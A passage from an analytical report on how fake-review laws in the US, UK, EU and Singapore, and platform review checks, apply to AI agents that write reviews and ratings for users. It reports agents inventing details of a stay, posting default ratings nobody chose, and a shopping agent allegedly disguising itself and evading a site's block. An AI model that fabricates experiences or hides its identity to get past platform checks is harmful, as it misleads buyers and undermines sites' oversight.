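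The central provision, section 465.2, prohibits businesses in paragraph (a) from writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or otherwise had experience with it, or what that experience was. A misrepresentation is material if it is likely to affect a buyer's decision. The paragraph covers the existence and experience conditions of an authentic review, but not the judgement or sincerity conditions. Elsewhere, the rule requires disclosure only from company insiders.

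Paragraph (b) applies to a business that buys false reviews of itself or of what it sells, or that spreads false testimonials about them. Paragraph (c) applies to one that obtains false reviews from its own officers, managers, employees or agents, or from their immediate relatives, for posting on another site. Both apply only if the business knew or should have known that the review was false. ("Agents" here doesn't mean software. Where the word appears in a related section, FTC staff explain that it means people such as representatives of advertising agencies and review management firms.)

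A booking site that emails every guest and publishes the replies is unlikely to be liable under these two paragraphs. They exempt sites that merely host reviews, and reviews that result from a general request to customers. A request sent only to guests who seemed happy doesn't count as general.

The review site Yelp objected to treating star ratings without text as reviews because it considered them virtually useless to other consumers. The FTC answered that people may still rely on those ratings and on the averages that include them. If Ana's agent praises the hotel in an ordinary Reddit discussion, the post isn't a consumer review because the discussion isn't a place meant for reviews. The post could still be a testimonial if the hotel paid for it.

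### What happened and what the guest thought

During the consultation, a trade association asked whether the rule was about a reviewer's experience or their opinion. The FTC replied that it concerns "what actually happened" when the person used the product, not simply what they thought of it. So FTC staff say the rule doesn't apply to a reviewer who claims to like a product but doesn't. If Ana gives five stars to a hotel she thinks deserves four, her review is insincere but not fake under the rule.

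The distinction makes the rule easier to enforce, because an investigator can find out whether the lift was broken on Tuesday but not whether Ana secretly found the breakfast dull. But the distinction also makes the rule a poor fit for the most damaging thing agents could do, which is to post scores that nobody chose.

Suppose Ana has told her agent to rate everything she buys, and it gives the hotel five stars with no text. Ana exists, she stayed at the hotel, and the stars describe no particular event. The rule also covers misrepresentation "by implication", so if the lift was out of order for a day, a lawyer could argue that five stars falsely imply a stay without serious problems. That argument is weak, since plenty of guests would give five stars despite a broken lift. The rating misleads readers more seriously by implying that Ana judged the hotel, but whether a reviewer made a judgement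 isn't among the three things the rule protects. A default five-star rating therefore probably falls outside section 465.2, even though a few hundred of them would mislead travellers more than one invented anecdote.

The rule doesn't prohibit text just because a machine wrote it. The FTC's first draft would have banned reviews and testimonials by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations warned that this would outlaw satire, and the FTC saw that it could also cover virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters some brands use in advertising. It therefore limited the ban to material misrepresentations. A footnote confirms that the rule covers AI-generated reviews, but the footnote is about people who use AI to produce large numbers of realistic fakes. If an agent turns Ana's true account into better English, section 465.2 doesn't make the result unlawful.

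The rule treats an agent's own assessment differently depending on how it is presented. In the final text, the FTC replaced "person" with "individual" in its definitions of testimonials and explained that it means a single human being. The change was meant to exclude endorsements by companies and public bodies, but software isn't a human being either. If Ana's agent posts a rating labelled "automated report on the checkout", nobody would take it for a guest's opinion, so it is probably neither a consumer review nor a testimonial. But if the hotel puts "Five stars, so easy!" on its home page without saying that software wrote it, consumers are likely to believe that a customer did. That makes it a testimonial that misrepresents the existence of the person giving it.

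The FTC also considered people with only partial experience of a business. A trade association asked about someone who had eaten a restaurant's food but never been to the restaurant. The FTC said this was legitimate experience, as long as the person didn't present it as more than it was. The same principle fits an agent that has seen a hotel's checkout but not its rooms.

### The five arrangements under the rule

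Whether a review is false under section 465.2 depends on what it conveys about the customer and the stay. The table applies that test to the five ways an agent can take part. It is an interpretation of the rule's text and does not cover who would be liable.

| | What could be false | Result under section 465.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated review | Anything the user makes up | Not false if the user tells the truth |
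| Drafted review | Details the agent adds | False if an added detail misdescribes the stay in a way that matters |
| Standing instruction, stars only | The impression that the user chose the score | Probably not covered |
| Standing instruction, with text | Events the agent guesses from records | False if they didn't happen and would matter to a buyer |
| Agent's own assessment | Whose experience it was | Not covered if clearly labelled; false if readers take it for a guest's stay |
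| Invented review | The stay, and sometimes the reviewer | False |

A drafted review can pass this test and still mislead readers. Ana's agent copied the phrase "quiet rooms" from the hotel's website, but the phrase passes because her room happened to be quiet and the rule doesn't restrict where a true statement comes from.

If a business supplies the words of a testimonial, the FTC expects the business to have a reasonable basis, "based on inquiry or otherwise", for concluding that those words are true of the person giving it. The FTC gives the example of its complaint against Google and the radio company iHeartMedia. It alleged that Google had asked radio presenters to record a standard script praising a smartphone and had refused to give them the phone when asked. The presenters were real people, but Google had no reason to think that the script described anything they had experienced.

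This expectation applies to the business being advertised, so it could bind the hotel but not an agent that drafts a guest's review. Suppose the hotel offers Ana a discount for a review and suggests the wording "I slept wonderfully in my quiet room", which her agent posts. The discount makes her review a testimonial, so the hotel needs some reason to believe that Ana slept well, and a booking record isn't one. An agent could sensibly hold itself to the same standard, because a language model that drafts from a few notes is also supplying words for someone else's experience. Asking Ana how she slept would be enough.

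### Who could be liable for an invented detail

Suppose Ana tells her agent only that the hotel was nice, and the agent writes that "the lift worked perfectly throughout our stay". Ana approves the draft without noticing the error. A traveller with a bad knee books a fourth-floor room and has to use the stairs. The sentence is a false account of Ana's experience, and it clearly matters to a buyer. The guest, the hotel, anyone who asked for the review, and the company that sells the agent all have some part in such reviews or something to gain from them.

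Ana isn't liable under the rule. According to FTC staff, ordinary consumers aren't liable for what their reviews say or leave out, even if they accept money for a five-star review. It would be different if she sold reviews as a business, for example by having an agent write them for fifty guesthouses at $20 each. A single person can count as a business under the rule. Only the authorities can enforce the rule, so the traveller can't sue anyone under it.

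The hotel isn't liable just because the false sentence helps it. It didn't write or buy the review, and it has no duty to check what guests post on other sites. It becomes liable if it copies the sentence onto its home page, because the sentence is then a testimonial and the hotel knows the lift was broken.

Hotels should also be careful about how they ask for reviews. Section 465.4 forbids businesses from offering a reward on condition that a review is positive or negative, even if the condition is only implied. One of the FTC's examples is a steakhouse that promises customers a $5 coupon and asks them to say how much they loved their visit. A person may dismiss this as a marketing cliché and complain anyway, but an agent that reads the request as an instruction could easily write that Ana loved her visit, so the wording may distort agents' reviews more than people's. The business is liable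 for making such an offer, but the guest isn't liable for accepting it.

The rule only partly covers Ana's cousin, who owns the guesthouse across the street. If the cousin writes a false review under Ana's name, the guesthouse has created it and breaks paragraph (a). If the cousin gives Ana a free dinner for a review of the weekend that never happened, the guesthouse has bought it and breaks paragraph (b). Trading reviews with Ana would also count as buying, because the definition includes payment with another review. But if the cousin only asks for a favour and Ana's agent writes the review, the provisions on insiders would not apply, because they extend only to spouses, parents, children and siblings. They would apply if her brother Luis owned the guesthouse. Section 5 might still apply to the cousin's business, and the review would be just as misleading for the next guest.

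The company that sells the agent is the most difficult case. Paragraph (a) covers any business that writes, creates or sells a false review, whatever the review is about. The developer is a business because it sells a service, and its model composed the sentence about the lift. Paragraphs (b) and (c) apply only if the business knew or should have known that the review was false, but paragraph (a) contains no such condition. The FTC also reads "create" broadly. A member of the public suggested that a business could evade the rule by having one person dictate a review and another type it. The FTC replied that a business that pays someone to transcribe a fake review is creating it.

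The FTC, however, says it wrote the rule for clearly unfair or deceptive conduct. Its examples under paragraph (a) include brokers of fake reviews, businesses that make up praise for their own products, and a business that employs a real consumer to write fifty reviews under different names. A developer whose agent adds one false sentence to an honest guest's review doesn't much resemble any of these. We also don't usually think the maker of a word processor writes its customers' letters, even when the software suggests the next phrase.

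Which argument is better depends on who decided to publish. If Ana reads the draft and presses "post", she makes the sentence part of her review and can naturally be called its writer. If the agent writes and posts the text under a standing instruction, no person chose the sentence. The developer's product did all of the writing, and the comparison with a word processor no longer holds.

If the developer did break paragraph (a), what it knew would affect how much it had to pay. The FTC explains that anyone who violates a rule of this kind is liable for the resulting injury to consumers, whatever they knew. To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances implied it knew. A developer surprised by a single invented lift would therefore risk only a claim for compensation. One that had received complaints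 about invented details for a year and changed nothing could also face civil penalties. This argument rests on the wording of the rule, and a court might read "create" more narrowly.

### The Rytr case

The FTC has changed its mind once about whether to hold the maker of a writing tool responsible for fake reviews. Rytr sells subscriptions to an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews. In a complaint published on 25 September 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews from very little input and that the details often had nothing to do with what the user had typed. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews.

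The complaint relied on two legal theories. The first, called "means and instrumentalities", was that a company breaks Section 5 if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The second was that the service was unfair because it was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid, with no benefits to outweigh it. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC approved the order on 16 December 2024 over the dissents of Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

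By the following year, Ferguson was the FTC's chairman. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr with the company's consent. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the facts in the complaint never amounted to a violation.

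The FTC describes three situations in which it or the courts have accepted the means and instrumentalities theory. Either a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, a product is deceptive by its nature, or a supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. In the FTC's view, Rytr fitted none of these. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material. It acknowledged that the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for the customer to edit. And it didn't allege that Rytr knew of any deception, or even that anyone had published a review generated by the tool.

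The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a serious weakness. A false review that stays in a user's account deceives nobody, and a user might generate a thousand reviews to test the software or train a fraud detector. The unfairness theory has the same problem, because it requires actual or likely harm to consumers.

Ferguson's dissent also compared Rytr to makers of pencils, paper and printers, since people can use those products to produce false advertisements too. This comparison is less convincing because a pencil can't add a detail, such as a working lift, to Ana's account of her stay, whereas the complaint's main point was that Rytr's tool supplied details its users hadn't given it. The defence that users could edit the drafts also works only if they do. Most participants in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues left AI drafts unedited, so a false detail in a first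 draft has a good chance of surviving.

The case could help or hurt developers of AI agents. An agent that books hotels, pays invoices and fills in forms has far more honest uses than a review generator, so it is harder to call deceptive by nature. But an agent can also post the reviews it writes, so investigators wouldn't need to guess whether a review had reached the public. Any records a developer keeps of its agents' tasks could also show what the developer knew.

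The decision to drop the Rytr order doesn't settle what "create" means in section 465.2, because the complaint was based on Section 5 and the FTC published it about a month before the review rule took effect. The FTC says it will continue to hold people accountable when they use AI to break the law. The decision suggests that under its present leadership, the FTC would rather pursue people who publish fake reviews than makers of general-purpose writing tools, though a later commission could return to the 2024 view.

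### Ratings given too early, and the size of the penalties

In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Sitejabber, a site that collects and displays reviews of online businesses, over ratings from real customers. The agency alleged that Sitejabber asked shoppers to rate their purchase as soon as they had paid, before they had received anything, and then presented the answers as ratings from customers who had experienced the product or service. Sitejabber agreed to an order forbidding such misrepresentations.

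The shoppers may have answered honestly, and their opinion of the checkout was probably accurate, but Sitejabber misled readers by the way it presented the ratings. An agent would mislead readers in the same way if it rated Ana's hotel on the day she booked it, whether it based the score on her known preferences or on an easy payment page. If she had bought a suitcase online, the agent would have to wait until she had used it, since a delivery email shows only that the parcel arrived.

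The maximum civil penalty was $51,744 per violation when the rule came out, and an inflation adjustment raised it to $53,088 in January 2025. A hundred fake reviews could therefore cost a business more than $5 million if a court treated each as a separate violation. The FTC notes that courts decide how to count violations and can set much lower amounts. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to companies it suspected of breaking the rule. A warning makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know its conduct was illegal.

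Agents could make investigations of reviews harder. The FTC lists signs that should make a business suspicious of reviews it has paid for. These can include reviews that appear too soon after a purchase, large numbers of reviews within a short time, and unnatural language. Honest reviews posted by agents may well show all these signs, because agents respond to emails within minutes and often write alike. Suppose a hotel group gives free stays to 200 travellers in return for honest reviews, and their agents all post on the same morning. The hotel group may have to investigate, even if every traveller dictated the review. The investigation would be much easier if each agent kept a record of what its user said.

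### The British test of genuine experience

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews outright since 6 April 2025. In its guidance on the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". According to the Advertising Standards Authority's guide *Fake consumer reviews*, the UK's advertising code now contains the same definition and bars fake reviews from advertisements.

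Whether a review is fake depends on what it is based on under the British definition, and on whether it gives a false picture of the customer's experience under the American rule. Suppose Ana's agent posts five stars after finding a booking confirmation and no complaint in her inbox. The rating would probably be fake under the British definition, because it looks like a guest's rating but is based on her inbox, although it probably falls outside section 465.2. The phrase "quiet rooms", copied from the hotel's website, is true of Ana's room and so doesn't break the American rule. In Britain it is at least doubtful, because it didn't come from her experience, though a court might still decide that one borrowed phrase doesn't make an otherwise genuine review fake.

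The British definition handles default ratings better, since readers care whether a score comes from somebody's stay. But it is harder to enforce, because an investigator can't tell from five stars and a valid booking whether Ana or her agent chose the score, and would need the agent's records or an answer from Ana.

The definition of a consumer review is also broad. According to the CMA, it covers reviews of products, traders or anything else relevant to a buying decision, even if a consumer didn't write them. An agent's rating can therefore be a consumer review. But it isn't fake if its label makes clear that it reports what software observed during a booking, because it then doesn't claim to be based on a person's experience.

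The ban applies to commercial practices, so it is unlikely to target Ana's own posts, but it does cover companies that help with fake reviews. *No more faux five-stars*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the regulator's guidance lists banned services, including selling reviews generated by software and helping people get fake reviews past a site's detection systems. A company that sold an agent for posting invented reviews, or designed one to disguise them from a site's fraud checks, would clearly risk violating the ban. The law is no clearer than in the United States about a general-purpose agent that occasionally invents a detail.

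The CMA can decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law, and can fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. In March 2026 it opened five investigations, described in its *Fake and misleading reviews*. It is looking at whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria, and whether the food company Pasta Evangelists gave customers discounts for five-star reviews without readers being told. It is also looking at whether the food delivery service Just Eat's rating system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers, and whether the car marketplace Autotrader and the review firm Feefo kept some one-star reviews from being published or counted. The CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced the investigations.

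None of these allegations depends on AI, but the concern about Just Eat would also apply to default ratings. A site that counted default ratings alongside those from real guests could mislead travellers even if it displayed every complaint. British law treats misleading star ratings separately from fake reviews, so a platform can be at fault for how it combines scores.

The CMA also advises shoppers to watch for AI-generated reviews that seem "a bit too slick" and to trust their instincts. Their instincts probably won't help much, since the people Meng and colleagues tested did no better than guessing. The advice could also lead shoppers to distrust an honest guest whose agent had corrected the grammar.

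### The European Union's two bans

Since May 2022, the EU's amended directive on unfair commercial practices has banned traders from submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products, or commissioning someone else to do so. Traders also may not claim that reviews come from consumers who have used or bought a product unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check.

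The duty to check has no counterpart in the FTC rule, which exempts sites that merely host reviews. The duty applies only to traders that claim their reviews come from real customers, so a booking site could avoid it by not making that claim. A site that does advertise "reviews from real guests" has to decide what counts as a reasonable check. Matching each review to a booking worked fairly well when guests had to type their own reviews, but a match is weak evidence that a guest had any part in a review that an agent could have posted automatically. As more people use agents, a reasonable check may have to include asking whether the guest chose the score.

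The ban on false reviews covers traders who commission them from anyone, so it would apply to Ana's cousin for commissioning the review of the invented weekend. It doesn't matter that Ana is a cousin rather than a sister, or that she did it for free. Ana isn't a trader. If she acts purely as a friend, European law on unfair commercial practices, like the FTC rule, focuses on the business that benefits.

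### Two cases from Singapore

The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) investigated a car cleaning and polishing business over AI-written reviews of services that real customers had received (*Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com*, 2025). One customer had found a review under her name that she hadn't written, and CCCS then confirmed with seven other customers that the same had happened to them. The reviews included customers' names, car registration numbers and photographs of their cars.

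Lambency's owner admitted that it had posted fake five-star reviews for two years. It had used ChatGPT to write the reviews based on the services each customer had received, and submitted them through a QR code that didn't require an account. It promised to stop, to notify customers whose details it had used over a four-month period, and to publish notices admitting what it had done. It also had to give customers six months to report other fakes, and to remove any confirmed ones within eight working days.

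These reviews drew on work that Lambency had done on real customers' cars. Under the three headings of the American rule, a lawyer for Lambency could have argued that only the customers' satisfaction was false. The CCCS reasoned more simply that fake customer reviews make a business look better received than it is. An Australian court reached a similar conclusion about Service Seeking, which published reviews that customers hadn't approved.

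Unlike Lambency, Ana's agent works for the customer, who may have told it to post. Her instruction would remove the complaint that someone used her name without permission, but not the concern about other buyers. They can't learn whether a customer was satisfied from a five-star review that software composed from a record of services, whoever told the software to write it. The business also gained from choosing its own score, so its ratings were probably more biased than those of an agent with no interest in the result.

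The owner of Sgcarmart, the site that published Lambency's reviews, told the CCCS that it was considering confirming reviews by text message or email. That would probably have stopped Lambency if the messages had gone to the real customers. It would be much less effective against an agent with access to its user's inbox, because the agent could open the message and confirm the review itself.

AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes the second case, a much larger operation. In September 2026, the regulator alleged that Julian Tung Yan Kai had provided fake review services to about 100 businesses. Tung allegedly combined AI-generated reviews with reviewers paid through the messaging app Telegram, and gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings. All of the laws discussed here are well suited to such a business because it sells reviews to companies that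 want better scores. An agent that accepted paid posting jobs on its user's behalf would be doing the same work as the Telegram reviewers, and under the FTC rule its user could no longer count on being treated as an ordinary consumer.

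## What review platforms allow and how they check

Fake-review laws mostly don't apply to Ana, but a review site can delete her review or close her account under the terms she accepted when she signed up, even if she has broken no law. Sites generally write their rules for account holders who type their own reviews, so applying them to an agent takes some interpretation.

### The written rules

Amazon, Google and SmartCustomer, a site where people review businesses, all require first-hand experience. Amazon's *Community Guidelines* (undated) forbid customers from reviewing a product before it arrives and ask for "actual experience with the product". SmartCustomer's *Our Review Integrity Policy & Guidelines* (undated) exclude second-hand accounts such as "my friend ordered from here". A Google spokesperson told the British consumer organisation Which? that the company's policies require real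 experiences, as reported in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*.

Amazon also asks for the reviewer's "sincere and unbiased opinion", and SmartCustomer removes reviews that "misrepresent sentiment". Both rules go further than the FTC's, which doesn't cover opinions. If Ana's agent gives her new suitcase five stars by default, the rating breaks Amazon's guidelines unless it matches her opinion. Amazon is also stricter than the FTC about family, barring reviews of products sold by friends or relatives.

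Amazon also doesn't allow product reviews that cover only the seller's service, the packaging, or the cost and speed of delivery. It directs those comments to seller feedback or customer service. An agent with a standing instruction therefore has almost nothing to put in a product review, because the messages in Ana's inbox are mostly about the delivery and the seller.

The rules on posting for someone else are harder to apply. SmartCustomer's ban on fake reviews includes "reviews submitted on behalf of someone else". Read literally, this covers every review an agent submits, even one that Ana dictated. But the phrase appears in a rule against fraud, next to paid reviews, so it is probably aimed mainly at people who post opinions that aren't theirs. If Ana reads a draft and presses "submit", she submits it herself. Tomás can't use his hands and needs an agent to press the button, and it would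 be unreasonable to call his review fake for that reason. A review posted under a standing instruction is much harder to defend, because the agent forms the opinion as well as submitting it.

Amazon used to have a similar rule. TechRadar's *Received an item for free?* quotes an earlier version of its guidelines that barred posting content "on behalf of anyone else". The current guidelines don't contain that phrase. They forbid impersonation, but that is a poor description of an agent using Ana's name with her permission.

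Sites disagree most about text written by AI. Amazon's guidelines don't mention it. SmartCustomer's *Our Review Collection & Fake Review Detection Process* allows AI writing help as long as the experience happened. But Tripadvisor has removed reviews for being AI-generated, and Google barred shops from supplying product reviews that AI had "primarily generated". So one site could keep an honest review that an AI drafted from Ana's notes while another removed it.

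| | Amazon | SmartCustomer |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand experience | Required, and the product must have arrived | Required; no second-hand accounts |
| Posting for someone else | Impersonation barred; no specific rule on posting with permission | Barred as a kind of fake review |
| AI-written text | No specific rule | Allowed if the experience is real |
| Automated access | Only for agents that identify themselves and that Amazon hasn't told to stay away | No specific rule in its review policies |
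| Date | Guidelines undated; agent terms updated 5 May 2026 | Undated; proof of purchase required since February 2026 for unsolicited reviews |

### What each check proves

Sites mainly check reviews by looking for a purchase, confirming the reviewer's identity, screening the text, or analysing the account's activity. All four checks become less informative when an agent uses a real customer's account.

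Purchase verification links the reviewer to a transaction. As a general threshold, Amazon lets customers post reviews or star ratings only if they have spent $50 on the site by credit or debit card in the past 12 months. Ana probably met this requirement without noticing, but a broker with 1,000 fake accounts would have to put at least $50,000 of purchases through them each year.

SmartCustomer's check depends on how the review came about. Since February 2026, Ana has had to supply proof of purchase if she visits the site on her own initiative. If a business requests the review through SmartCustomer's automated tool, SmartCustomer marks it as verified because the request followed a confirmed transaction. If the business invites her in some other way, SmartCustomer doesn't mark the review as verified, though it sometimes audits these reviews against the business's customer records.

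Asking for a receipt keeps out people without one, but an agent with access to Ana's email can find hers and upload it within seconds. The automated route is even easier, because the agent can answer the request and earn the verified mark before Ana reads the message. Verification can also give a default rating more influence. Amazon says its AI-generated review highlights use only reviews from verified purchases, so text that Ana's agent made up about the suitcase could appear in the summary that other shoppers read first.

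Identity verification shows that the account belongs to a real person. SmartCustomer offers it through a company called Persona, in addition to the proof of purchase. If the site allowed only one account per verified person, verification would stop Ana from posting again as the imaginary "Marta K.". But it wouldn't show who was using the account on a particular day, so anything Ana's agent posted would still count as coming from a verified person.

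A site could repeat the check for every review, for example by asking for a fingerprint on Ana's phone. That would show she was there when the review was posted, but not that she had read it. It would also make posting more work, and guests with moderate opinions would be the most likely to give up. Many averages are already distorted because these guests don't post reviews.

Text screening looks for wording typical of fakes, such as the same sentences under many names. Amazon bans repetitive text, and SmartCustomer's software looks for signs of deceptive or AI-generated reviews, among other things. Even software that recognises AI text can't tell whether Ana's suitcase lost a wheel. Amazon also allows ratings with no text, which leave nothing to screen, so this check misses default stars.

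Behaviour analysis examines how a review was submitted and what else the account has done. Amazon checks links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history, among thousands of other data points. SmartCustomer looks for unusual submission patterns, coordinated reviews and mass posting. These signals are useful against brokers because a broker can easily vary the wording of a thousand reviews with a language model, but still has to post them from accounts it controls, usually quickly enough to satisfy a client.

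This check is the most likely of the four to detect an agent in a real buyer's account, but it flags unusual behaviour rather than false reviews. If an agent posted one default rating a week from Ana's own laptop, its activity would look much like hers.

### Thirty honest reviews in ten minutes

Suppose Ana catches up on her reviews by dictating a score and a sentence to her agent for each of 30 purchases. The agent corrects the grammar and posts all the reviews within ten minutes. Ana has used every product she reviewed.

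Ana's account had one review in three years and then 30 in an evening, so it could look like one that a broker has bought or stolen. If her agent uses a browser on a remote computer, as ChatGPT Work does, the sign-in also comes from an unfamiliar place. Other customers' agents may sign in from the same place, which makes unrelated accounts look connected.

If Amazon finds "unusual reviewing behavior", it may limit a customer's ability to submit reviews. When it rejects or removes a review for breaking the guidelines, the customer can't review that product again, so a false alarm could permanently prevent Ana from posting her real opinion of the suitcase there. At SmartCustomer, a software flag alone doesn't necessarily lead to removal, and the site may ask the reviewer for more information.

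False alarms would also become more common as more people used agents this way. Suppose a site has 100,000 reviewers, of whom 1,000 are manipulators, and it flags anyone who posts 20 reviews in an hour. If 600 manipulators and 100 honest customers do so, 86% of the flags are correct (600 out of 700). Then another 5,000 honest customers start using agents and post 20 overdue reviews each within an hour. The site flags 5,700 people, and only about 11% of them are manipulators. The site can keep the rule and punish thousands of honest customers, or relax it and let more fraud through.

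Ana's agent could avoid being flagged by spreading the 30 reviews over a month, but a careful fraudster would do the same. Amazon's terms also forbid agents to hide what they are by mimicking the speed or pattern of human activity. The agent would do better to ask Ana about each product once she has had time to use it. Her reviews would then be spread out because she formed her opinions at different times.

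### How much the checks catch

Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. Automatic removals rose 53% from 2023. The 4.5 million removed reviews equal about 7% of the 61 million that people posted that year, a total reported in SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Trust Signals to Boost Brand Visibility* puts removals in 2025 at 7.8 million, up 73% from 2024.

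That increase could mean more fakes, more reviews overall or better detection. None of these figures shows how many fakes remained or how many honest reviews Trustpilot removed by mistake. In 2024 its software took down about 4 million reviews. If it was wrong about 1% of them, it removed about 40,000 honest reviews.

Researchers at the consumer group Which? listed a fake business on Google and bought reviews for it from a broker. The reviews appeared, even though Google had told the researchers that automated systems scan every review before publication. Reviews from the broker also appeared on Trustpilot, but more slowly. If sites can miss reviews of a business that doesn't exist, they are unlikely to catch a default rating that an agent posts for a customer who did buy the product.

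### Whether agents have to identify themselves

A site could avoid mistaking Ana's agent for a review farm if it knew that an agent was at work. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves. *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a page from the terms archive ConductAtlas, reproduces the clause from Amazon's Conditions of Use, last updated on 5 May 2026. An agent must include its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with every request to identify its software. It must not complete or get around CAPTCHAs, and it must truthfully answer any prompt asking whether it is a human or a computer. It must also stay away from the site if Amazon has asked it to.

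ConductAtlas, which tracks the terms of 352 platforms, marks this clause as unique. It also notes that Amazon can close the accounts of customers who give non-compliant agents access. Ana could therefore lose her account because her agent's developer chose not to identify the agent, probably without her knowledge.

The outcome of Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity over shopping agents will also affect agents that post reviews. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Kaba also alleged that when Amazon blocked Comet that August, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. Perplexity responded publicly that "Amazon should love" a tool that makes buying easier, Customer Experience Dive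 reported.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet browser from making purchases on Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order.

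On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the decision by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the reasoning. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as where to click. The user's own browser then sends the requests to Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person. They considered the assistant a tool, so they concluded that the user had accessed Amazon. They also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users of such browsers to criminal charges.

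The decision depends on the user's own browser contacting Amazon, so it may not protect an agent like ChatGPT Work, whose browser runs on a remote computer. It also leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user is also the person most likely to have broken those terms.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), it filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the August decision depended on which computers had contacted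 Amazon.

The evening before, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a popup message that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Constantin also reports a more commercial objection, that agents bypass the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages.

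Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable for reviews, whatever its motives in shopping. Using that information to block every agent, including one that types for Tomás, is harder to justify. Developers also have a reason to hide their agents as long as identifying them is likely to get them banned. Perplexity, for example, declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. A site that admitted identified agents, perhaps with a limit on how much they could post, would give developers less reason to hide them.

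### Labels for readers

Even if an agent identifies itself to Amazon in the user-agent string, shoppers who read its reviews won't see that. Amazon labels reviews from Vine, its programme for giving free products to selected reviewers, and SmartCustomer labels reviews as organic, automated or invited. Neither platform's review policies mention a label for reviews posted by agents. Readers could misunderstand SmartCustomer's "automated" label, which means that software sent the request for a review, and assume that software wrote the review.

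Amazon could already display "posted by an AI agent" beside an agent's star rating, because its terms require agents to identify themselves when they submit one. But the label would appear only on reviews from agents that followed the terms, and a hidden agent's reviews would still look like a person's. Readers tend to rate reviews lower when they think AI wrote them, so the label would put reviews from compliant agents at a disadvantage.

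The label would also be the same for the four stars Ana dictated and a default five-star rating. Shoppers need to know who chose the score more than who submitted it. Sites could add a question to the review form, such as "Did the customer choose this rating?" An agent could lie, but truthful answers would let the site count Ana's four stars in the average and leave out default ratings.

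## Likes, votes and recommendations of people

A review describes what happened to a customer, but a like or a petition signature may not describe anything. Ana misleads no one by signing a petition to save a park she has never visited. By signing, she allows others to count her as a supporter and hold her to that position. If she recommends a former colleague who turns out to be bad at the job, the employer will take her next recommendation less seriously.

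Endorsing is in one way easier to delegate than reviewing. An agent can't stay at a hotel for Ana, but it can press "like" once she has said yes, and there is no text for it to get wrong. However, a like conveys only her decision, so if the agent decides for her, readers learn nothing about what she thinks.

### How one vote leads to others

People treat a large number of likes as a sign that something is good, and this affects their own votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this effect in *Social influence bias*, on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an early positive vote and others an early negative one. A positive first vote made later positive votes 32% more likely, as Sterner's survey reports.

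According to MIT News, comments given an added positive vote ended up with scores 25% higher on average. Negative votes attracted more negative votes, but other readers cancelled them out with positive ones. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

The votes had to be random because good comments attract early votes anyway. Taylor (2013) adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the extra vote didn't seem to bring in a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion.

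On Reddit, a larger site of the same kind, negative votes had a lasting effect too. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) found that a random positive vote raised a post's final score by 11.02% on average, and a negative one lowered it by 5.15%. The results may differ from those of the earlier experiment because Reddit uses votes to rank posts, so a negative vote can push a post down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct the score. The site in the earlier experiment ranked posts only by time, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016).

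Agents can react to a post within minutes, so their likes would often be among the first. If Ana's agent likes a hotel's post that she hasn't seen, it adds a false like, which may also lead several people to like the post.

### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

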